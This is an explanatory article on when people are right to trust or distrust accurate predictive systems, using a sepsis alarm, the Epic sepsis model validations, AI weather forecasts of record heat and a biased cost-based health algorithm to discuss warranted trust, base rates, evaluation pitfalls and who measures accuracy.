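# When to trust an accurate predictive system, and what withheld trust says about its design

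## What trust in a predictive system is, and when it is warranted

A predictive system is a model or set of rules that uses facts about a case to produce a forecast, risk score, classification or recommendation for a person to use. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients whose condition may worsen, and banks use them to score loan applicants. The person who receives the output often makes the final decision, and people often decline to act on the output even when the system has done well in tests. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about when people are right to decline.

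An alarm warns a hospital nurse that one of her patients is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She looks at the patient, sees nothing wrong, dismisses the alarm and continues her round. The alarm scored well in its maker's tests before the hospital bought it. Is she wrong to dismiss it?

Scoring well can mean several things. Sensitivity is the share of patients who develop sepsis for whom the alarm sounds. Specificity is the share of patients who do not develop sepsis for whom the alarm stays silent. If a system gives probabilities, calibration is how closely they match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk develop sepsis. All three measures describe groups of patients, but the nurse is dealing with one patient at a time.

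Whether she was right to dismiss the alarm depends either on how reliable it is on her ward or on what she had to go on at the time, and these two standards can give different answers. The patient's outcome does not settle the question. If he stays well, she may have ignored a good alarm on one of the occasions when it was mistaken, and if he falls ill, she may still have had every reason to doubt it.

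### Acting on an output and believing in it

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. A nurse whose hospital requires her to call a doctor at every alarm relies on the alarm even if she thinks it is worthless. She overrides the system when she dismisses an alert or acts against a recommendation. Trust is an attitude that combines the belief that a system will do a stated job with acceptance of the risk that it will not. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do that job under the conditions of use.

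Researchers have often confused trust with related concepts. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) complain that many papers on explainable AI (methods meant to show users why a model gave the output it did) make trust their goal without defining it, so an experimenter can easily mistake cooperation or confidence for trust. They also point out that trust depends on more than a system's trustworthiness. The user's expertise, personality and culture matter too, as does the difficulty of the task, and people often trust systems that do not deserve it.

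To distrust a system is to believe that it may fail at a stated job and to refuse to take that risk. A nurse on her first shift who has never heard of the alarm has no view of it, so she neither trusts nor distrusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists the possibility of doing neither among the fairly uncontroversial points about distrust. It adds that distrust is more than a decision not to rely on someone, since I may decide not to rely on a colleague because she is busy.

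### Jacovi and colleagues on warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the three-part definition of warranted trust that researchers still use, including Benk and Sokol (2026) in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*.

Trust requires risk, which means the user must see some outcome as bad for her and as possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses a credit score risks the applicant defaulting, and she can trust the score only if she understands that it could be wrong. If she already knows whether the applicant will default, or the outcome doesn't matter to her, trust is not involved. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people in an experiment whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

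*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a person takes a risk only by deciding something, while a danger comes from outside. The nurse takes a risk when she follows or dismisses the alarm. Her patient has no say in that decision, so he faces a danger, and on Luhmann's view it makes little sense to ask him to trust the alarm.

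Trust also has an object, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. A contract is a behaviour, stated or assumed, that the user believes the system will keep to, such as accuracy, equal performance across racial groups, or the protection of personal data. Each contract holds only in a context. A model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training samples can do badly on others. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle a simple document and that it will crash on a long one. Specifying the contract also helps with a dispute about whether trust and distrust can coexist. Peters and Visser cite psychological work in which people both trust and distrust the same system, while according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one cannot trust and distrust someone about the same matter. Hoffman's example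 fits both views, because he trusts and distrusts the same word processor, but for different tasks.

The verdict on a system can change with the contract a user has in mind. Suppose a classifier sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, no better than guessing. If it does better on some kinds of applicant than on others, and an explanation reveals this pattern to the loan officer, she can tell which of its answers to use, even though its accuracy is unchanged. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that what people call trust in a model's correctness is really trust that they can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. A failure mode is a kind of case or condition in which a system goes wrong in a recurring way, and a nurse may not know any of an alarm's failure modes even if its overall score is excellent.

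Finally, trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. They suggest testing for this by experiment. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive visual interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a well-funded project can afford both, but the interface does not make the predictions any better. If someone ruined the model and left the interface alone, her trust would stay the same. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, though in that case she is lucky and it won't let her down. They cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues (2018) in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

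Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a system's trustworthiness could cause trust, one intrinsic and one extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the system really reaches its output, and that process has to match what she already thinks good reasoning on the task looks like. A small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson with no idea how an expert should approach the problem gains no intrinsic trust from following it. The match can be partial. Someone who knows only that the number of commas in a text should not affect the answer can still check whether it does. Among people, a doctor can earn intrinsic trust by backing her claims with respectable studies.

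Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The user may rely on an expert's word, the system's record since it went into use, or its results on a test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. In each case she is trusting an evaluation, and her trust is warranted only to the extent that the evaluated cases resemble the ones she will meet. A difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use is called distribution shift. The nurse cannot see her alarm's reasoning, so her trust must rest on evaluation, and so far only the maker has evaluated it.

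### Doubting a system that turns out to be reliable

By analogy with warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues define warranted distrust as distrust caused by the system's lack of trustworthiness.

Suppose the alarm is excellent on the nurse's ward, but she has no way of knowing this. Nobody has shown her any results. The system is opaque, meaning that she cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. The last few alarms she remembers were false alarms. Because the alarm has no defect that could have caused her distrust, her distrust is unwarranted by definition. The definition therefore does not distinguish her careful distrust from that of a nurse who dismisses the alarm because she dislikes its colour.

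A defender of the definition could reply that the careful nurse is doubting a different contract. European guidelines for trustworthy AI list transparency as a requirement, and Jacovi and colleagues treat each requirement as a possible contract. An opaque alarm may well break that contract, and distrusting its transparency would then be warranted. But the nurse was wondering whether her patient was about to fall ill, not whether the alarm was transparent, and the alarm is good at forecasting illness. Applying the definition means judging her as if she already knew how good the alarm is and could tamper with it to see what happens. That is appropriate for a researcher in a laboratory, but the nurse has neither that knowledge nor the chance to experiment.

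Philosophers who write about trust between people have long distinguished two standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" both for trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence, and for trust that is well-grounded because the person trusted is trustworthy. Trust can be justified even when that person is not trustworthy. It is clearer to keep "warranted" for the causal notion and to call trust or distrust "reasonable" when the user's evidence supports it, whether or not the system turns out to be reliable, so the careful nurse's distrust is reasonable even though it is unwarranted.

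Philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies trust. Internalists hold that the person who trusts must have access to the reasons that justify it, while externalists hold that it is enough if a reliable process produced the trust, whether or not she knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with each view. Internalism is too strict about the many small cues, such as body language, that people respond to but cannot list. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong probably rests on such cues. Externalism asks too little of people with a lot at stake, who should sometimes be able to justify their decision to trust, and the same presumably applies to distrust. The causal definition of warrant is externalist, while reasonableness leans internalist, though it need not require the nurse to list her evidence.

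Others have argued for something like the second standard. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws on the theory of expert testimony to argue that a user should hold back from deferring to a system when, among other things, the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, or a comparably reliable authority disagrees. Either can happen even when the system's output is correct. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses a certified scoring system to set premiums. They argue that a customer may have good reason to distrust the score because the insurer earns more if the system overestimates risk, even if the system never does. This distrust extends beyond the system to the people who deploy it, so it differs somewhat from the nurse's doubt about the forecast.

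If the nurse has no evidence about the alarm, she cannot reasonably conclude that it is bad. But she can reasonably think that it may fail, and when a patient's life is at stake, that can be enough reason not to depend on it. This reasoning does not excuse her if she has kept herself ignorant. If the results from her own ward have been in her inbox unread for a month, not knowing them is a poor excuse for distrusting the alarm.

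### Four combinations

A system may be reliable or unreliable, and the user's evidence may or may not support trusting it. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on misplaced trust and distrust in medicine, discusses a larger set of such cases, including several examples that apply here.

In the best case, the system is reliable and the evidence shows that it is. For example, a patient accepts a drug recommendation because the system has performed well and been properly validated or, since few patients can judge such things, because a regulator approved it on the strength of randomised trials. This trust is reasonable, and it is also warranted if the history and the approval would have been different had the system been worse. Distrusting the system despite this evidence would clearly be a mistake. The article gives the example of a user who rejects a sound system because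 he believes that the Jewish head of the company behind it is part of a world conspiracy.

A user may lack the evidence to justify trusting a system that is in fact reliable. In the article, a patient trusts such a system merely because it is convenient. The advice is good and no harm follows, but the article still objects, because someone who trusts in this way will eventually trust a bad system too. The careful nurse also lacks evidence that her alarm is reliable, but she withholds her trust. She loses the benefit of a good alarm, and her patient may be harmed as a result. The remedy is to give her the evidence, because she reasoned correctly from what she had.

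In the third combination, trust is reasonable but the system fails. Suppose the alarm passed a careful trial on the nurse's own ward last year, but a software update last week cut off one of its data feeds without warning. She trusts the alarm, and her evidence supports that trust, but the alarm fails. She may even have formed her trust in the right way, and it may be out of date only because she hadn't heard about the change.

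When a system is unreliable and the evidence does not support trusting it, trust is both mistaken and unjustified, as when a patient believes in a bad system because of an aggressive marketing campaign. Distrust is correct here, but people can still distrust the system for bad reasons. A patient from an ethnic minority has a good reason to distrust a diagnostic model if they know it was trained only on data from other populations. Someone who distrusts the same model because of an imagined secret cabal is right only by accident.

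The evidential standard differs from *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* on one point. The article describes a user who gets one dangerous, outlying recommendation from a generally trustworthy system and, for that good reason, distrusts the system. It classes this as misplaced distrust, accepting that the user may be right to ignore the recommendation but holding that it is disadvantageous to disregard the system altogether. The difficulty seems to arise because "distrust" can refer to either the recommendation or the system. A strange recommendation is good evidence against that recommendation and supports overriding it, but it is weak evidence about the system's general performance, much as one piece of sound advice from a charlatan is weak evidence in his favour.

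### Whether machines are the kind of thing one can trust

Some philosophers think that talk of trusting a predictive system rests on a category mistake. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. If my alarm clock breaks, I may be annoyed, but it has not betrayed me. Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. Her account does not depend on feelings of betrayal. In one of her examples, her partner comes to count on her to make dinner every night, though she has made no commitment to do so. If she stops, he has no grounds for complaint, because he was relying on her, not trusting her. An alarm clock cannot commit itself to anything, on any ordinary understanding of commitment.

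In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) used this line of thought to criticize the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had recommended that people build a relationship of trust with AI. He considers three accounts of trust. The affective account requires emotional states and the normative account requires that the trusted party can be held responsible, and AI meets neither requirement. AI does meet the requirements of the rational account, which treats trust as a kind of calculation about performance, but Ryan holds that this is just reliance. He also thinks that talk of trusting AI does harm because it shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use the system. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise argues that medical AI systems can be reliable, and people can rely on them, but they cannot be trustworthy. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who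 sat on the Commission's group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

Defenders of the idea of trust in AI have mostly replied by adopting a less demanding concept of trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) sorts them into those who adapt philosophical theories of trust to AI and those who treat trust in AI as different from trust in people. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adopts Philip Nickel's account, in which trusting a medical system means giving it discretion over some question, such as a diagnosis. Jacovi and colleagues have a reply to Hawley, from whom they took the idea of the contract. The contract places the obligation on the developer, so there is a commitment and a human party who can be held to it.

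Whether we call the nurse's attitude to the alarm "trust" or "reliance" makes little difference to her. Under either name, we still have to ask when relying on the alarm would be warranted and whether her refusal to do so was reasonable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) already uses the language of reliance, since its full title includes the phrase *A Normative Framework for Warranted Reliance*. Jacovi and colleagues reserve "trust" for machines to which people attribute intentions, and call the attitude to other machines reliance. Few nurses attribute intentions to a sepsis alarm, so their account of warrant is useful to her only if it also applies to reliance.

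It is still useful to distinguish trust from reliance, because people sometimes act on outputs they do not believe, either to follow a rule or for lack of time. A hospital that counts how often its nurses respond to alarms learns about their reliance but very little about their trust, in the thin sense of a belief plus an accepted risk. Ryan's warning about responsibility still applies. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* observes that a patient who distrusts a doctor out of prejudice wrongs the doctor. The critics are right that a machine cannot be wronged in this way, so groundless doubt about it harms its users and the people in their care.

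### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

In a 1997 paper on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the field's terms for the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. According to Jacovi and colleagues, misuse results when trust exceeds trustworthiness, and disuse results when trustworthiness exceeds trust. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

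John Lee and Katrina See set the aim in 2004, in the subtitle of their paper *Trust in Automation*: "designing for appropriate reliance". A user relies appropriately when she follows the system where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. (Much of this literature also speaks of "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches trustworthiness, which has nothing to do with the calibration of probabilities.)

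No overall level of trust will achieve this. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. A user who always follows it goes wrong ten times. If she becomes more sceptical and follows it in a random half of the cases, she will accept about five pieces of bad advice instead of ten, but she will also reject about 45 good ones. Peters and Visser argue more generally that lower trust only reduces reliance on good and bad advice alike, and that users protect themselves from bad advice by finding reasons against relying on it in the particular case. They therefore want researchers to study distrust as something useful in its own right.

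Benk and Sokol also object that matching trust to trustworthiness requires someone who can say which outputs were correct, and that for many decisions nobody can. They describe a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, whose app recommends the left fork because it is shorter. The left fork is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. The app was right about the distance, and asking whether he should have trusted it misses most of what went wrong. The objection is weaker against forecasts than against the decisions people base on them. A ward will usually find out whether a patient develops sepsis, but the alarm could be neither right nor wrong about whether to wake him at three in the morning for a blood test, on a modest risk and after two bad nights.

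## What a good track record shows about the next case

Suppose the alarm's maker now shows the nurse test results in which the alarm had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The alarm has just sounded for the patient in front of her, and she wants to know how likely he is to develop sepsis. If only 2% of the patients on her ward develop sepsis, the answer is about 16%, though many people would say 90%.

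### From a test score to one patient

If 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, an alarm with 90% sensitivity sounds for 18 of them. With 90% specificity, it also sounds for 98 of the 980 patients who won't. Of the 116 alarms, 18 are correct, or about 16%. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. Most of the alarms are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are true ones.

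The same sum works for any alarm. If p is the share of patients who will fall ill (the base rate), then the probability that a patient is ill, given that the alarm has sounded, is

sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

On a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same alarm would sound 260 times and be right 180 times, or 69% of the time. The nurse therefore needs to know how common sepsis is among patients like hers, as well as the alarm's sensitivity and specificity.

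An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be worth having. Before it sounded, her patient's risk was 2%, and now it is nearly eight times as high. Silence is also informative, since only 2 of the 884 patients who don't set off the alarm fall ill. Whether a 16% risk justifies a blood test depends on the drawbacks of the test and the harm a delay could do, but the alarm being "90% accurate" doesn't mean that the patient is probably septic.

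Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when the event is rare. The alarm is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients. An alarm that never sounded would be correct for 980, an accuracy of 98%, but would find no cases. Medical researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC leaves out the base rate, so the nurse cannot work out the 16% from it alone.

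### How much a clean record proves

The nurse might prefer to go by experience. Suppose she has looked after 15 patients with sepsis since the hospital bought the alarm, and it caught all of them. How often could it still miss a case?

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record over 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and one over 30 trials with a rate of up to 10%. For the nurse's 15 patients, the limit is nearly one in five.

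Only patients who develop sepsis provide evidence of how often the alarm misses it. To be confident that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of cases, someone would have to see it catch 300 in a row. At 20 cases per 1,000 patients, that means following about 15,000 patients, more than any nurse will follow on her own ward.

The trials also have to be independent. A system that rescores each patient every 15 minutes produces hundreds of scores during one stay, but they all concern the same person and illness. Likewise, a heatwave that breaks records at a thousand neighbouring places in one week is closer to one trial than to a thousand.

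### Groups inside the average

A model that is correct for 90% of 1,000 patients may be correct for 94% of the 900 in the majority group but only 54% of the other 100, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Good calibration can hide the same thing. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of sepsis and 200 of them develop it, as predicted. The 1,000 include 200 cancer patients whose treatment has weakened their immune systems, and 80 of these develop sepsis. Of the other 800 patients, 120 do. The real risk is 40% for the cancer patients and 15% for the others. A nurse on the cancer ward who relies on the model because it is well calibrated will underestimate her patients' risk by half.

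Testing the groups separately would expose the fault, but only if someone thinks of the right groups. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a test of general performance may differ from a test of whether a system treats a particular group badly, and that evaluators can design test sets for the latter. Small groups remain hard to check, because even a perfect result on 30 patients is compatible with a failure rate of 10%. Each patient also belongs to many groups, by age, ward, diagnosis and medication, so evaluators cannot test every combination.

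### What the sums take for granted

So far we have assumed that the maker's figures hold on the nurse's ward. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind using test data this way. The data must accurately represent the cases the system will be used on, with correct labels and a fair sample. Conditions must not shift much over time. And the metric must represent the contract, so that a system can score well only if it can do the job the user wants. Each assumption has caused trouble for systems with good published scores.

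### The Epic sepsis model

By 2021, more than half of American hospitals were using health-record software made by Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a sepsis model that uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was based on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

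In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Its alerts were correct 12% of the time.

Most of the gap comes from differences in what each side counted as sepsis and when they dated its onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians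 noticed, at the time they noticed it. Singh added that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis was not wrong. Epic's large dataset could not help with this, because adding cases labeled the same way makes the results more precise without changing what the model predicts.

A later study looked more closely at timing. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal criteria. The Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because the doctor was already worried, a problem researchers call label leakage. When the patient later met the criteria, an evaluator would count a successful prediction, although the doctor had learned nothing from it.

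Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
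| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians were treating for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria.

Leakage explains only part of the fall. Early in a stay the record contains less information, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, and they attribute the difference to its dependence on what clinicians had already done. The study covered one medical centre. An Epic spokesperson replied, in Becker's Hospital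 Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, that organisations with other workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. Both could be true, since an alarm might speed up the treatment of patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the model have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital cannot take any single figure as the model's accuracy.

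Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It beat the old version at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, so the first version's worst fault seems to have been fixed.

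Even an accurate model can still raise mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of alarms were right. The site with the best AUROC, 0.92, had few sepsis patients, and only one alarm in five there was right. An alarm counted as right if sepsis developed at any time during the stay. For sepsis within the next four hours, which is closer to what a bedside nurse wants to know, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alarms to find one case.

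An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the model did much better or worse than the group's base rate would predict. But the average also leaves out some patients. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

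### Weather the model has never seen

A patient population can gradually come to differ from the test cases without anyone noticing, but weather forecasters can identify exactly which days had conditions outside past experience.

Physics-based forecasting models solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Since 2022, AI models that learn from decades of past weather have matched or beaten them on most standard scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast did better than the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. Those scores average over the whole globe and every day in the test period, so they hide differences between places. One study in the review found that AI models beat the European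 Centre's forecast on extreme temperatures in the tropics but did worse at higher latitudes. The scores also give little information about how well a model predicts record-breaking heat, which is becoming more common as the climate warms and is by definition hotter than anything in the local history from which the model learned.

Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues ran the first global test of AI models on record-breaking events and found that the models underestimated both how often records would fall and by how much. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and also conclude that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, though they call the evidence narrower than for ordinary extremes.

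*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) complicates this result. It compared three AI models with the European Centre's physics-based model on the same records in the same year, 2022. The physics-based model tended to score better when forecasts were scored only on occasions when a record fell, but the AI models generally did better when the scores also penalised false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, while the physics-based model's errors were mostly false alarms.

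Scoring forecasts only on the occasions when a record fell rewards anyone who forecasts a record every day, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Scoring every occasion can also introduce bias, since one of the scores in the study penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

Part of the trouble is that the two kinds of model produce different kinds of forecast. Suppose there is a 70% chance that tomorrow reaches 36 degrees and a 30% chance that it reaches 41, and the record is 40. An AI model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast the mean, 37.5 degrees. If the day reaches 41, the model has missed a record, even though its forecast may have been based on exactly the right probabilities. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible day, which may be the 41-degree one.

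*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares only systems that forecast a range of outcomes. Over land in 2022, two AI systems predicted record heat better than the European Centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based runs with slightly different starting points. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the AI systems, but its overall scores were still worse. *Beyond the record* (2026) also finds probabilistic AI systems ahead on most variables, even when conditions exceeded local records. Messori and colleagues left preprints out of their formal review, which may partly explain why its conclusion differs.

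The heat results come from a single year, which had far fewer independent heatwaves than record-breaking grid points. Still, they count against the simple argument that a model must fail on anything more extreme than its training data. Shift is a reason to doubt that an old score still applies, and testing the system on shifted cases is the way to find out. Even with such a test, which system is better depends on the user. In a study that Messori and colleagues describe, the European Centre's physics-based forecast was worth more to people who could protect themselves cheaply, because it caught more extremes, while its AI forecast was worth more where protection was expensive, because it gave fewer false alarms.

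### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A system can also predict its target accurately when the target is a poor stand-in for what people want to know. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case in 2019, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for the sickest, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost is easy to measure, and sick people tend to cost more.

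Black patients, however, had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from about 18% to about 47%. The cost predictions were roughly accurate for both groups, so an evaluator who checked calibration against cost separately by race would have found nothing wrong.

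Sepsis models have a milder form of the problem. Many are trained on a standard research definition, Sepsis-3, which dates the onset of sepsis from signs of infection and organ damage. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition. Reading a case summary is easier than noticing a deteriorating patient on a busy ward, so the clinicians might have been slower in practice. But a model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset perfectly, with three hours' warning, would still alert staff an average of four hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment. Radiologists have similar disputes about the labels on scans.

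### Predictions that make themselves true

Once people act on a system's predictions, its record no longer shows what would have happened without it. Imagine a model that predicts which patients in a coma after cardiac arrest will die. It rates 100 patients as hopeless. With full treatment, 80 would die and 20 would recover. Their doctors trust the rating and withdraw treatment, and all 100 die. The hospital's records now show that all 100 predictions were correct, which makes the model look more accurate than it did before the hospital began using it.

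van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse models of this kind, whose use harms patients while the model continues to separate good outcomes from bad ones. They also draw an odd conclusion about calibration. Suppose that 20% of the patients to whom a model gave a 20% risk died before the hospital used it, that 20% of such patients still die now, and that the same holds at every other level of risk. Then the decisions based on the model have not changed the death rate at any level. Perfect calibration both before and after a model comes into use is a sign that it has done nothing to the outcome it predicts.

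Acting on a prediction can also make it false. If a doctor responds to the nurse's alarm with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false in the records. Past treatment can distort a model's predictions even before anyone uses it. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a prediction of sepsis can be self-fulfilling. In the 2026 validation of Epic's model, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to do both can help turn its own prediction into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four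 health systems had already been using alarms from the old version, so any effect of those alarms on the records would be part of the baseline. A cleaner test would record the model's scores without showing them to anyone. The researchers considered testing both versions this way but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care.

### Who measured the accuracy

The nurse would struggle to discover any of this herself. She hears every false alarm, but when the alarm misses a case, she notices nothing until the patient is ill. She cannot follow 15,000 patients or know whether the maker's test counted predictions made after doctors had begun treatment, so her trust has to rest on someone else's evaluation.

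If a user takes an expert's word about a system, whether the expert deserves trust is, as Jacovi and colleagues note, an ordinary question about trust between people. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes what an expert might look at under computational reliabilism, a view that Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend. On this view, validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge can justify trust in an opaque medical system. None of these requires the user to see inside the system, but somebody has to do the work, and it will rarely be the person at the bedside.

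A developer that scores its own system chooses the cases, the definition of the outcome and the timing, and it profits from a good result, though it also knows the system best and has the data. Even an honest developer's score can mislead, as the first Epic model showed. Singh argued at the time, in a post quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), that Epic's models deserved extra scrutiny because the company also controls the platform on which hospitals run them. The Michigan researchers described their 2021 study as the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. By then the model had been on the market for about three years.

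A developer's figures can also be right. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 for the second version, and the independent study found much the same. But Epic's range for the first version, 0.76 to 0.83, had also looked respectable, and a hospital with nothing but Epic's figures could not have known that only the second would hold up. Users who cannot test a system therefore need an evaluator who doesn't depend on its sale, and it is reasonable for them to withhold trust until they have one.

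An independent evaluation still has to fit the user's own case. Biegert and colleagues had no forecasting product to sell, but their ranking of the weather models changed with the scoring method they used. In the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, the risk score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or be overwhelmed by alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. A system can also stay in use after a bad result. Epic reported that in August 2025, four years after the first independent validation, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

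## Whether trust requires knowing how a system works and fails

Suppose an independent team tests the alarm on enough patients in the nurse's own ward, and it does well. She still doesn't know how it produces its warnings. Some philosophers think this doesn't matter, because a reliable process gives people good reason to believe its results even if no one understands it. Others think even the most careful test leaves out something she needs to know.

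### The case for trusting what nobody understands

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) define this more exactly, calling a process opaque to someone who does not have access to all the steps that justify its result and could not check them all. An engineer who knows a processor's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". Nobody can do the same for a large simulation, because it has too many steps for a person to check. If belief required checking every step, scientists could not believe most of their computers' results.

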